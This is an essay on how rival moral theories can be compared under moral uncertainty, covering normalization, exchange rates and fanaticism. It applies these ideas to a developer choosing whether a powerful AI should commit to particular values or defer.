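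The challenge is strong for that pair of theories. But a general sceptic must also deny the easy comparisons, including the one between humans-only and all-sentient utilitarianism. Tarsney adds that moral uncertainty is not the only source of incomparability. Someone might believe that duties to country and duties to family are incomparable, but it would be absurd to infer that investors should stop maximizing their expected returns. The sensible course is to compare where possible and use some other rule elsewhere. Tarsney calls a group of theories that can be compared with one another a comparability class.

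Sceptics also have to say what an uncertain person should do. Gracely, Gustafsson and Torpman recommended following the theory in which one has most credence. Gustafsson has since rejected this rule in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, because in some sequences of choices it leads to a course of action that is worse in expected moral value on every theory the person takes seriously. Gustafsson finds the same flaw in several other rules that avoid comparison, so sceptics who adopt one of those rules face the same objection. Hedden takes the more radical position that the search for a theory of deciding under moral uncertainty is doomed. On this view, moral facts, unlike many ordinary facts, are in principle accessible to everyone, and ignorance of them arguably does not excuse.

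### Reading comparisons off the shape of the scores

Some philosophers accept that a theory supplies only its scores but think the scores are enough to set a unit, using a feature of their overall pattern such as the distance between the best and worst options. Ted Lockhart proposed treating this distance as equal on all theories and compared the idea to counting every voter's ballot equally, however strongly voters feel. A later section considers such rules as ways to decide when no real comparison exists. As an account of how theories really compare, the idea is attractive because it answers the arbitrary-unit argument without adding anything to the theories and limits how far any one of them can outweigh the rest.

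MacAskill and colleagues argue that it gets the easy cases wrong. Suppose an animal's life has half the value of a human's on the all-sentient theory, and there are three options.

| Option | Humans-only theory | All-sentient theory, agreeing about humans | All-sentient theory, with ranges equalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans or animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

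Equalizing the ranges makes a human life worth one-fifth as much on the all-sentient theory as on the humans-only theory. Someone who came to care about animals would then have to value humans less than before, which seems wrong, because they could have found more value in the world without losing any of the value they saw in humans.

In another of the book's examples, a man called Meursault starts with common-sense morality and drifts towards nihilism. He stops believing that art has value, then that he has reasons to help other people, and finally that even his own happiness matters. The natural description is that he sees less and less value in the world. If all theories must have the same range, however, his remaining reasons grow stronger each time he stops valuing something. When he stops caring about others, his own happiness becomes more important than ever. The total value he sees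 stays the same until the last step, when it drops to nothing.

A person's beliefs about how values compare can also matter. Suppose Abel is unsure whether only pleasure has value, only accomplishment does, or both do. He is certain that if both do, the accomplishment produced by one of his options is worth twice the pleasure produced by another. This gives him some reason to keep the two-to-one ratio when he compares the pleasure-only theory with the accomplishment-only theory, but equalizing the theories' ranges gives a one-to-one ratio. Beth is certain that pleasure and accomplishment would be incomparable if both had value, yet equalizing ranges still gives her an exact comparison between the two single-value theories.

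The book's last objection is that two theories can share the same pattern of scores and still differ in how much is at stake. Suppose a woman gives her family's welfare extra weight and then comes to value everyone equally. She may have decided that family ties add nothing, so her family matters less than she thought, or that she has the same kind of tie to everyone, so strangers matter more than she thought. Both new views rank every option and every gamble identically, but for different reasons. It would be fitting for her to feel disappointed after the first change of mind and connected with strangers after the second.

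If this is right, step 3 of the arbitrary-unit argument is false, because a theory includes an account of why acts are right or wrong as well as a ranking. A sceptic can reply that the woman has described one theory in two ways, and that the difference in feeling comes from where she started. So the example is only as strong as the intuition that she could be unsure which version to believe. Defenders of shape-based comparison face a harder choice. They can dismiss the intuitions about humans and animals, but those intuitions were much of the reason for thinking comparison possible.

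### Shared content

Jacob Ross and Sepielli suggested finding a pair of options whose difference in value is the same on both theories. The difficulty is to explain what makes it the same, and the example of Annie and Betty defeats the explanation in terms of ratios. Tarsney looks for shared kinds of value instead. Clara is certain that pleasure has value and unsure whether beauty does. Let a hedon be a unit of pleasure, and an aestheton the amount of beauty worth one hedon if beauty has value at all. Clara has no doubts about pleasure, so she can measure everything in hedons:

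expected value = hedons + (credence that beauty has value) × aesthetons

With a credence of one half, she should sacrifice up to half a hedon for an aestheton. The method can also link theories that have nothing in common. Someone unsure between a pleasure-only theory and a knowledge-only theory can compare them if they also have some credence in a theory on which both pleasure and knowledge matter, because that theory sets a rate of exchange between them.

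Whether a value matches across theories depends on the reasons behind each theory. Clara might think that pleasure has value independent of anyone's attitudes if hedonism is true, and that otherwise morality consists only in pursuing whatever people value. Pleasure would then appear in both theories but might not have the same value in each. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, therefore bases comparison on the whole content of theories, including the claims about the nature of morality that support them.

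The same approach partly answers the matching argument. Suppose Simone is unsure between utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to people below some threshold of welfare. If she thinks the extra weight reflects the value of fairness, the theory gives the worse off more weight than utilitarianism does and the better off the same weight. If she thinks that people above the threshold can no longer demand that others value their welfare equally, the theory gives the better off less weight than utilitarianism does. Even if she can't explain the extra weight, she can plausibly say that the interests of the worse off count between one and two times as much as they do on utilitarianism. This range is narrow enough to settle many of her decisions.

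MacAskill and colleagues object to comparing theories by their shared content, using an example with three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge. On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each kind of value keeps its worth from one theory to the next, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that anyone who believes in these theories must also hold some belief that explains why pleasure is worth more on one than on another. MacAskill and colleagues think this begs the question, since sceptics deny that anyone must have beliefs about how theories compare. The objection counts against shared content as a complete account of comparison, but Tarsney's argument does not require a complete account, and he concedes that comparability classes may turn out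 to be "few, small, and far between".

### A scale outside the theories

MacAskill and colleagues favour treating choiceworthiness as a real property, which options have to some degree whichever moral theory is true. This would give a scale that does not depend on what theories share. They compare choiceworthiness with mass. Two physical theories can disagree about how heavy an object is, and we can ask by how much, because both theories concern the same quantity. The proposal follows an account of mass on which a world where everything was twice as heavy would differ from ours, even though the relative masses of objects would be the same.

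The proposal explains what would make an exchange rate correct, but it requires believing in such properties. MacAskill and colleagues think this is a small further commitment for anyone who already believes in moral facts, though they admit that a person with some credence in the opposite account may still face incomparable theories. The proposal is less helpful for finding the right rate. For every positive k there is a separate version of each theory with stakes k times as large, and a person has to divide their credence among the versions by ordinary moral reflection. Some versions are easy to dismiss, such as a prioritarianism on which a year of an affluent person's life is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism. For many pairs of theories, this method can rule out extreme values of k without identifying a precise one.

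Stefan Riedener's constructivism does without the independent scale and grounds comparisons in how an ideally reasonable person would deliberate about what to do while unsure between the theories. Ross similarly suggested that if someone with 10% credence in one theory and 90% in another ought to do what the less likely theory recommends, then at least nine times as much must be at stake on the less likely theory as on the other. Constructivism needs no unfamiliar moral properties, and it explains how a comparison can hold between two theories that contain no information about each other.

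MacAskill and colleagues say that Ross's version of the idea gets the order of explanation backwards. Suppose Kate has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending and 20% in Singer's view that she has strong duties to the poor. It seems that she ought to give some of her money away because much more is at stake on Singer's view, so the stakes explain the verdict. A constructivist can accept that Kate reasons from the stakes to the verdict and still hold that nothing beyond reasonable deliberation makes her view of the stakes correct. In practice, a developer who sets k by asking whether deferring seems reasonable cannot then use k to show that it is, because the argument would be circular. They would have to set k by judging simpler cases and then apply the same rate to the AI decision.

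### Comparing desires instead of theories

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes a way to avoid comparing theories and divides the problem of comparing them in two. The Reference Problem is that theories may be about different kinds of quantity, which would make them incomparable. The Scale Problem is that even theories about the same quantity have arbitrary units. Makins replaces each theory's score for an option with the strength of the agent's own desire for that option, supposing that the theory is true. All the numbers then measure the strength of one person's desires.

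The method also covers theories that have no scores, such as the Ten Commandments, because a person can suppose that lying is forbidden and ask how much they would then want to avoid it. The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that desires can be compared only under the same supposition. Makins replies that people compare desires across suppositions all the time, for instance when they want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains.

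This may be a good account of what it is rational for a person to do, given what they care about, but it is less suited to a choice on behalf of everyone. Makins allows agents' desires to reflect a compromise between moral commitments and self-interest. A company that stood to profit from committing early could therefore count the profit in its scores and be rational by this standard. Whether deferring was rational would also depend on who made the choice, even if everyone had the same credences.

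*Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi, 2022) argues that whether such a comparison is justified depends on how a person came to be uncertain. Inti is torn between her own intuitions about eating fish. If animal suffering is negligible, she scores eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. If it matters as much as human suffering, she scores eating at −6, and avoiding stays at −1 because her frustration is the same. With equal credences, eating averages −2.5 and avoiding −1, so she should avoid the fish. Her comparison is justified because she built both hypotheses herself and used one unit throughout. Extani is unsure whether to trust Singer or W. D. Ross, an earlier philosopher who held that people have several distinct basic duties. Even if he found scores that each philosopher endorsed, he would have no reason to think that they used the same unit.

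An AI development team that takes a theory of welfare from one group of experts and a theory of rights from another is in Extani's position in Aboodi's example. A single developer whose own intuitions conflict may be in Inti's position, but she would still have to justify the claim that her unit stayed the same.

### Disagreements about an AI's values

Some disputes about what a powerful AI should aim at are between views that agree on much else. For example, a developer might be unsure between two total-welfare views that agree about humans and animals but differ about digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers. Their welfare counts as much as anyone's on the inclusive view and for nothing on the exclusive view. If the developer only doubts whether such minds feel anything, the uncertainty is about facts, and the two possibilities already share a unit. The dispute between the two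 views has the same form as the case about humans and animals, so it is natural to give a human life the same value on both.

Suppose one commitment would lead to 10 billion flourishing humans, and another to 1 billion humans and 1,000 billion digital minds that flourish equally. The first outcome counts as 10 billion flourishing lives on both the exclusive view, which counts only humans, and the inclusive view, which also counts digital minds. The second counts as 1 billion on the exclusive view and 1,001 billion on the inclusive view, so it has the higher expected total at any credence in the inclusive view above 0.9%.

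The common unit does not necessarily favour deferring. Suppose that deferring would keep 90% of the gap on each view. At 10% credence in the inclusive view, committing to include digital minds has an expected score of 101, compared with about 98 for deferring. In expectation, deferring loses more on the inclusive view than it can gain on the exclusive view. A developer who finds this unacceptable is objecting to swamping, since the two views share a unit.

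Other rival theories in population ethics also agree about some cases. A view that counts only existing people, like the one Bostrom uses to reason about the timing of superintelligence, agrees with totalism about benefits to people alive today. Totalism and critical-level theories also agree about the value of making an existing person happier, because the critical level matters only when someone new comes into existence. In each case the theories disagree about which lives to add up, but the part they share provides a unit for comparing them.

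Common ground between views depends on the reasons behind them. Suppose a developer used to value humans more than other creatures because humans are rational, and now thinks that digital minds matter as much as humans. The developer may believe that digital minds are rational in the same way, which leaves the value of humans unchanged. Or the developer may have stopped believing that rationality adds any value, and so value a human life less than before.

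Total welfare and rights are much harder to match. On T1 only welfare has value, and on T2 only people's control over their own lives and institutions does, so the two theories share no kind of value. A theory on which people have a right to settle their own future raises the same difficulty, especially if the right is a limit on what anyone may do rather than a good to increase. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares averaging such incomparable quantities to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius, though its argument assumes that some solution will be found.

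The developer can compare the strength of reasons across T1 and T2 if they also have some credence in a mixed theory on which welfare and self-government both matter and trade off at a definite rate. But they must also believe that welfare is worth the same on the mixed theory as on T1, and that self-government is worth the same on the mixed theory as on T2. Someone like Beth, who thinks that welfare and self-government would be incomparable even if both mattered, can't compare the theories this way, and she makes no obvious mistake.

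Extreme cases may still set limits. Tarsney gives the example of pushing one innocent person in front of a trolley to save another and also prevent $1,000 of damage to a third person's car. It seems clear that the wrong of killing, on a Kantian view, is greater than the good of protecting the car, on a utilitarian one. A developer could likewise reject values of k on which a trivial loss of self-government outweighs the happiness of billions, or on which no loss of self-government could outweigh a moment's extra pleasure. There may be many values of k between those extremes that the developer has no good reason to exclude.

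## How the exchange rate settles the verdict

Suppose the theories can be compared after all, and the developer knows the exchange rate, k. Multiplying every T2 score by k converts the whole table to T1 points. The last three columns give the totals for a developer with a credence of one half in each theory.

| Option | Expected choiceworthiness | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: commit to T1's values | 10p | 5 | 5 | 5 |
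| B: commit to T2's values | 10k(1 − p) | 2.5 | 5 | 25 |
| S: lock in today's law and custom | 2p + k(1 − p) | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| D: defer | 4p + 9k(1 − p) | 4.25 | 6.5 | 24.5 |
| Best option | | A | D | B |

All three columns use the same credences and the same facts about what each option would lead to, so the verdicts differ only because the exchange rate changes.

Deferring beats A when 9k(1 − p) is greater than 6p, and it beats B when 4p is greater than k(1 − p). It always beats S. So deferring is best exactly when

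2/3 < k(1 − p)/p < 4

The middle term is the weight of T2 relative to T1, which combines the exchange rate with the credences. If it is very large, the one point that deferring loses on T2 outweighs the four points it gains on T1. If it is very small, the six points that deferring loses on T1 outweigh its gains on T2. Deferring can therefore win only when neither theory has too little weight relative to the other. At k = 1 and p = 0.5, deferring scores 13 of a possible 20 points, while each commitment scores 10.

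Overestimating k can lead to a larger loss than underestimating it. If k is far higher than the developer thought, deferring loses at most a tenth of what is at stake, because it scores 9 out of 10 under T2. If k is far lower, the loss can reach six-tenths.

The highest exchange rate at which deferring wins is six times the lowest, whatever the developer's credences. The range is 2/3 to 4 at p = 0.5, 6 to 36 at p = 0.9, and about 0.07 to 0.44 at p = 0.1. A developer who can estimate k to within a factor of two will often have an answer. If they have only ruled out absurd values, as with Tarsney's trolley and the damaged car, they will probably find that all three verdicts are still possible.

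The width of the range depends on the shares kept by deferring. Writing d₁ and d₂ for the shares on T1 and T2, the condition becomes

(1 − d₁)/d₂ < k(1 − p)/p < d₁/(1 − d₂)

A developer who thinks waiting carries almost no risk, and so puts the share on T1 at 0.70, finds that deferring is best at exchange rates from 1/3 to 7. With a 10% chance that someone seizes the decision during the wait, the shares fall to 0.23 and 0.70. The lower limit (about 1.1) is then above the upper limit (about 0.8), so deferring is not best at any exchange rate. This happens whenever the two shares add up to 1 or less.

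### Two natural scales for one view

Shared content was the most promising way to find k for views that agree on a good deal, but even for those views it may leave two natural answers that are thousands of times apart. MacAskill and colleagues show this with the example of Harry, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. On a simplified ordinary morality, an animal's welfare counts one ten-thousandth as much as a human's. On the rival view, the welfare of all animals, including humans, counts equally. Harry could get from the first view to the second by raising the weight of animal welfare to the human level or by lowering the weight of human welfare to the animal level.

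In the example, Harry's own interest gives him 0.01 units of reason to eat chicken and 0.001 to eat a vegetarian meal. The harm to animals gives him 1 unit of reason against eating the chicken. Under ordinary morality, a unit of reason from Harry's own interest counts 10,000 times as much as a unit from harm to animals.

| Harry's options | Ordinary morality | All equal, animals raised | All equal, humans lowered |
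|---|---|---|---|
| Eat chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Eat vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Don't eat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns differ only by a factor of 10,000, so they give the same rankings and ratios. But if equality means raising the value of animals to that of humans, Harry should eat vegetarian once his credence in equality passes 0.9%, whereas if it means lowering the value of humans to that of animals, the threshold is 98.9%. MacAskill and colleagues treat the two columns as separate versions of the view, and think a person may have credence in either. They find the same ambiguity in the view that letting someone die is as bad as killing them, which could mean that letting die is much worse than people suppose or that killing is much less bad.

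The same problem arises with digital minds. The exclusive view in the earlier comparison gave them no weight, and lowering humans to that level would leave a view on which nothing matters. This comparison therefore uses a human-first view, on which a digital mind's welfare counts a thousandth as much as a human's, and the inclusive view, on which they count equally. The two possible commitments are still 10 billion flourishing humans or a mixed future of 1 billion humans and 1,000 billion digital minds, and deferring still keeps 90% of the gap on each view. Scores are in billions of human lives, as the human-first view values them.

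| Option | Human-first | Inclusive, digital minds raised | Inclusive, humans lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the human future | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Commit to the mixed future | 2 | 1,001 | 1.001 |
| Defer | 9.2 | 901.9 | 0.9019 |

The best option now depends on the scale as well as on the credence.

| Credence in the inclusive view | Digital minds raised | Humans lowered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Defer | Commit to the human future |
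| 25% | Commit to the mixed future | Commit to the human future |
| 60% | Commit to the mixed future | Defer |

If digital minds go up in value, deferring is best for credences between about 0.1% and 7%. If humans go down in value, it is best between about 47% and 99%. No credence supports deferring on both scales, and at 25% the scales support opposite commitments.

One reply is that people should always hold the human value fixed. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people value suffering directly and know what it is worth from their own experience. Learning that the brain has fewer neurons than scientists thought would not make anyone's pain matter less. On this account, uncertainty about the value of a chicken or an artificial system is factual uncertainty about how far it has something like the experiences people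 already value. If this is right, the developer should use the column in which digital minds go up.

This is persuasive for a developer who is unsure what digital minds feel, but less so for one who has stopped believing that rationality adds value and so values humans less than before. The post also concedes that there may be several human reference points, such as a pain and a considered preference, with no fixed rate between them. It concedes too that its argument is weaker for disputes such as that between total utilitarianism and views that count only some people.

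### Averaging over exchange rates

A developer who can't choose between two scales might give each some credence and average them, but the result depends on which unit stays fixed. Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty* gives an example in which two elephants and a human are about to suffer, and a rescuer can help either the elephants or the human. The rescuer gives equal credence to counting every animal equally and to counting each in proportion to its neurons, with an elephant having a quarter as many as a human. Measured in human units, helping the elephants is worth either 2 or 1/2, which averages 1.25, so the elephants should come first. Measured in units of the elephants' relief, helping the human is worth either 1/2 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so the human should come first.

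The same thing happens in the developer's table. Suppose p is 0.5 and the developer gives equal credence to k = 0.1 and k = 10. With T1's unit fixed, the average value of a T2 point is 5.05 T1 points, and the verdict is to commit to T2's values. With T2's unit fixed, the average value of a T1 point is 5.05 T2 points, and the verdict is to commit to T1's.

The choice between these calculations depends on where the developer's doubt lies. A developer who is sure how much welfare matters, and doubts only how much self-government does, should fix T1's unit. One with the opposite doubt should fix T2's. If the developer thinks either theory might matter ten times as much as the other, the stakes average out, so the effective rate is 1 and deferring wins. But to say where the doubt lies, a developer must be able to ask how much one theory matters without referring to the other, which requires something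 like the independent scale that MacAskill and colleagues propose. Reducing Suffering doubts that any such scale exists and rejects the averaging altogether, except when the uncertainty is factual.

Even with a unit fixed, the average exchange rate depends mostly on the high-stakes scale. Each rate is weighted by its credence, so at equal credence a rate of 100 adds a hundred times as much as a rate of 1. If Harry divides his credence in equality evenly between the two scales, the total credence in equality at which he should eat vegetarian rises only from 0.9% to 1.8%. A developer with p = 0.5 who is certain that k = 1 should defer. If they move a little over 3% of their credence to k = 100, the average rate passes 4 and they should commit to T2's values.

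MacAskill and colleagues find it plausible, up to a point, that the high-stakes scale should dominate in this way, but they worry about cases where the credence in it is very small. It is hard to say how small that credence should be. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that the usual tests of a moral theory, such as plausible verdicts and simple principles, cannot distinguish between versions that differ only in how much is at stake, which leaves only raw intuition. The average exchange rate may also not exist. For example, with a credence of 1/2 in a rate of 2, 1/4 in a rate of 4, 1/8 in a rate of 8 and so on, each rate adds 1 to the sum, which grows without limit.

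### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it lets theories with tiny credence swamp the others. Suppose the developer is 99% sure of T1. Deferring is then best when k is between 66 and 396. At k = 100, the 1% credence in T2 makes the developer defer, although they are almost certain that committing to T1's values would be far better. At k = 1,000, it makes them commit to T2's values. So fanaticism can count for or against deferring, depending on how extreme the stakes are.

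Infinite stakes make the problem worse. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism and gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying. If the ban makes lying infinitely bad, then lying has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and he must let the ten people die. By the same reasoning, a developer with even slight credence in an absolute ban on deciding humanity's values on its behalf would have to defer forever. But they should also have slight credence in an absolute duty not to wait, which makes the expected choiceworthiness of both options undefined.

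As with swamping, MacAskill and colleagues reply mainly that the problem also arises outside moral uncertainty, since nobody should be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven. They add that the absolute ban also has two natural scales. If the ban and utilitarianism agree about how much a life matters, then lying is infinitely worse on the ban than utilitarians think. If they agree about how bad a lie is, then saving a life is almost worthless on the ban and enormously important on utilitarianism. On their numbers, Doug should lie as long as his credence in utilitarianism on the second scale is at least 1/99 of his credence in the ban.

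Finite stakes can have a similar effect with realistic numbers. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) compares totalism (the "Total View") with a person-affecting view that counts only existing people. Suppose the present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to cut the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. For 7 billion people, the sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives. If humanity would otherwise last a million years with 7 billion people per century, 70 trillion lives are at risk, and the expected gain is 700 million. The sacrifice is a net gain of 693 million lives on the Total View and a net loss of 7 million on the person-affecting view, so the Total View decides the matter if our credence in it is more than about 1% of our credence in the person-affecting view. In a second case, about settling 100,000 planets, the ratio of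 the stakes is 100 million to one.

These figures assume that both views value a benefit to an existing person equally. Greaves and Ord find the result much less clear when they use methods that fix the unit by the pattern of each theory's scores. The Total View's dominance can also favour either committing or deferring. In the developer's table, T1 is a view of this kind, and a very small k leads to A because waiting puts a vast future at risk. A developer who thought that an early commitment was more likely to destroy that future would score D above A on T1, and the same dominance would then favour deferring.

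Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) formally define the complaint in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. A rule is fanatical at a given level of credence if, for any starting set of theories and options, the whole ranking can be determined by adding theories whose combined credence is no higher than that level. They prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however low. Their example is a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. On a utilitarian view with 99% credence the rooms score −1 and −2, and on a duty-based view with 1% credence they score −10,000 and −1,000. The expected totals are about −101 and −12, so the robot chooses the second room, as the duty-based view recommends.

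Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. A trimmed mean drops the most extreme scores for each option, up to a set share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. It is immune to fanaticism up to that share. The highest median picks the option with the best middle score, weighted by credence, and is never fanatical. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the median ignores every other theory once one has more than half the credence. In the developer's table, it would choose A whenever p is above 0.5 and B whenever p is below it, so it could recommend deferring only at exactly 0.5. Trimming a tenth at each end would have a milder effect, and a developer 99% sure of T1 would then choose A at any exchange rate. Both rules also need more than an exchange rate, because they compare the levels of scores. In general, the theories must therefore share a zero point, which interval-scale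 theories do not have.

Another proposal is to cap the stakes, for instance by converting choiceworthiness into a utility that levels off. Baker shows that a cap prevents fanaticism but hides real differences. If one theory has 100,000 at stake and another 10,000, a cap of 100 makes them look equal, and a person with 49% credence in the first and 51% in the second would follow the second. A person who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to cap at all, and the stakes of that question are far higher under an uncapped rule. Ignoring small probabilities would make a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certain prize of a penny look like a free penny. Baker still concludes that fanaticism counts heavily against maximizing expected choiceworthiness, because rival rules such as following one's favourite theory avoid it.

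Some philosophers would accept the fanatical verdicts. For uncertainty about outcomes, Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) defends preferring a tiny chance of trillions of blissful lives to the certainty of saving one life. Greaves and Ord take a middle position. They agree that people should not let a minute credence that setting cats on fire is good govern their choices, and that handing a wallet to a mugger who promises astronomical rewards seems wrong. But people sensibly insure their homes against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening. Greaves and Ord think that a credence in the Total View should probably not be below 1%, given how seriously philosophers take it, so letting that view decide choices about extinction is more like buying insurance. They add that rejecting expected value for moral uncertainty because of such results would not be unreasonable.

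By that test, a developer with substantial credence in both T1 and T2 is not being mugged by either theory, and can let the higher stakes count at any moderate exchange rate. The calculation resembles the mugging only where it assigns a few per cent of credence to a rate of 100 or more, because little supports that credence except the thought that such a rate might be correct.

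## Range and variance normalization

A developer who finds no good reason to prefer one exchange rate to another still has to choose between deferring and committing. Normalization gives them a rule for setting the rate. The developer picks some feature of a theory's scores, such as the distance between its best and worst options, and rescales every theory so that this feature is the same size for all of them. They then maximize expected choiceworthiness as usual. They don't need a view on how much is at stake on T1 compared with T2, because the rate follows from the scores alone.

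### The two rules

Lockhart proposed the best-known rule in 2000 under the name Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. It treats the best option in a situation as equally right on every theory, and the worst option as equally right too. To apply it, one subtracts a theory's lowest score from each of its scores and divides by the range, which is the gap between its highest and lowest scores:

R(X) = [CW(X) − lowest score] ÷ [highest score − lowest score]

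MacAskill and colleagues illustrate range normalization with two theories that have equal credence. Three options score 10, 9 and 0 on one theory and 0, 90 and 100 on the other. Without rescaling, the last option has the highest expected score, 50 against 49.5 for the middle one. But the other theory's scale of 0 to 100 is only a choice of unit. If both theories run from 0 to 10, the middle option's expected score is 9 and the other two get 5 each. This seems right, because the middle option is nearly the best on both theories.

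The variance rule uses all of a theory's scores, not just the two extremes:

1. Find the mean of the theory's scores, μ.
2. Take each score's difference from the mean, square it, and average the squares. This is the variance.
3. Take the square root to get the standard deviation, σ, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the mean.
4. Subtract the mean from every score and divide by the standard deviation: Z(X) = [CW(X) − μ] ÷ σ.

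Statisticians call the results z-scores and use them to compare quantities in different units. Subtracting the mean is only a convenience, since it shifts every option's expected total by the same amount. A theory that gives every option the same score cannot affect the choice. Its range and standard deviation are both zero, so both rules leave its scores unchanged.

In the developer's table, the T1 scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3.74. The T2 scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4.53.

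| Option | T1 score | T1 z-score | T2 score | T2 z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: commit to T1's values | 10 | 1.60 | 0 | −1.10 |
| B: commit to T2's values | 0 | −1.07 | 10 | 1.10 |
| S: lock in today's law and custom | 2 | −0.53 | 1 | −0.88 |
| D: defer | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0.88 |

Both columns of scores run from 0 to 10, so the range rule gives k = 1, and deferring is the best option when the credence p in T1 is between 0.20 and 0.60. The variance rule treats 3.74 points of T1 as equal to 4.53 points of T2, so k is about 0.83, and deferring is best when p is between about 0.17 and 0.55.

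The rules therefore disagree when p is a little above 0.55. At p = 0.58, deferring scores 6.10 under the range rule and committing to T1's values scores 5.80, so the developer should defer. Under the variance rule, deferring scores 0.37 and committing scores 0.47, so the developer should commit.

T2's pattern of scores explains the difference. T2 scores S and A low and D and B high, so every score is far from the mean. On T1, deferring is exactly at the mean and S is close to it. Four scores that run from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation between 3.54, when two are at 5, and 5, when two are at each end. T2 is near the upper limit and T1 is near the lower one. Giving them equal standard deviations shrinks T2's gaps by about a sixth, and deferring's whole advantage over A comes from those gaps.

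The same limits mean that, with four options, the rates from the two rules differ by at most a factor of about 1.4. This maximum grows with the number of options and reaches 10 with 200 options.

### What the rules are for

People have defended rules like these for different purposes, and some objections apply to only one purpose. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three purposes in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The most ambitious is to state how theories really compare, so that the best and worst options on T1 would be as far apart as they are on T2. The earlier case of humans and animals counts heavily against this. When someone came to care about animals, equalizing ranges made a human life worth a fifth as much to them as before, and equalizing variances gives almost the same figure, 22%.

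A developer might instead accept that there is a true comparison between moral theories but set it aside when deciding, because a theory on which nearly every choice is momentous would otherwise have too much influence. Such a theory resembles a "utility monster", an imaginary person whose desires are so strong that satisfying them would always outweigh satisfying everyone else's. A society might give that person's desires less weight than their real strength implies.

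The two views about digital minds show the drawback of doing this. They agreed about humans, but the gap between the commitments was 9 billion lives on the exclusive view and 991 billion on the inclusive one. The range rule makes those gaps equal. Deferring is then the best option whenever credence in the inclusive view is between 10% and 90%, so the inclusive view no longer swamps the other. But a human life now counts for less than a hundredth as much on the inclusive view as on the exclusive one, although the developer had good reason to think it counted the same on both.

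The remaining purpose is to find a fair scale where no true comparison exists. This resembles range voting, in which every voter scores each candidate on the same scale, say 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. Nobody has to believe that one voter's 10 expresses as strong a feeling as another's. MacAskill and colleagues recommend normalization only for this purpose, which also best fits T1 and T2.

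### Equal say

The economist Amartya Sen criticized a rule like Lockhart's long before anyone applied it to moral theories. Economists had proposed comparing people's preferences by setting everyone's worst alternative to 0 and best to 1. Sen replied that one could just as fairly set the worst to 0 and make each person's scores add up to 1. When everyone has the same number of options, this equalizes the distance from the mean to the minimum. Sepielli made the same complaint about Lockhart's principle and asked why one should not equalize the distance from the mean to the maximum.

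Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors reply that a rule is not arbitrary if it serves an aim better than its rivals do. They propose the aim of equal say, which means that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on the decision. Lockhart had similarly defended range normalization by saying that it does not "play favorites among moral theories", but he did not show that it gives theories equal influence.

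The aim is precise enough to rule out the alternatives that Sen and Sepielli mentioned. If one theory scores three options at 10 and one at 0, and another scores three at 0 and one at 10, neither seems to deserve more influence than the other. But the distance from the mean to the maximum is 2.5 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second, so equalizing that distance makes each point of the first worth three points of the second. Equalizing the distance from the mean to the minimum has the opposite bias. The two theories have the same range and the same variance, so normalizing by either one treats them alike.

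Some critics reject the aim of giving theories equal say, because a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. If a decision matters little according to some theory, they argue, that theory should have little influence on it, and this wrongs nobody. MacAskill and colleagues accept this for theories that can be compared. Where no comparison exists, they answer, it makes no sense to say that more is at stake on one theory than on another, so the critic cannot appeal to a difference in stakes. But the absence of a fact about relative stakes does not make the stakes equal. Equal say is better understood as a rule against favouring a theory without a reason, and a critic can reasonably ask why the developer may not favour one.

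The objection is weaker if the credences measure how widely a society supports each theory. Szabo and colleagues, who want artificial agents to respect the range of moral views in a society, interpret credences this way. Ignoring a theory would then be unfair to those who hold it. A developer choosing on humanity's behalf might prefer to read p this way, but p would then measure support for T1, not how likely T1 is to be correct.

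### The absolutist at the door

Range normalization can fail by its own standard. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a woman gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a version of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

Suppose she normalizes over every option she might ever face. The absolutist view puts almost all options at one of two levels, forbidden or permitted, so a single lie spans its whole range. On the utilitarian view, it takes ten billion lives of agony to reach the bottom of the range. Equalizing the ranges makes the lie as bad on the absolutist view as that catastrophe is on the utilitarian one. She must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist view is only 0.000001%.

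This is a strong objection, because the rule was meant to give theories influence in proportion to their credence. Variance normalization does better because a theory with two clusters has a large standard deviation relative to its range, while one with a few extreme outliers has a small one. T2 loses weight in the developer's table for the same reason.

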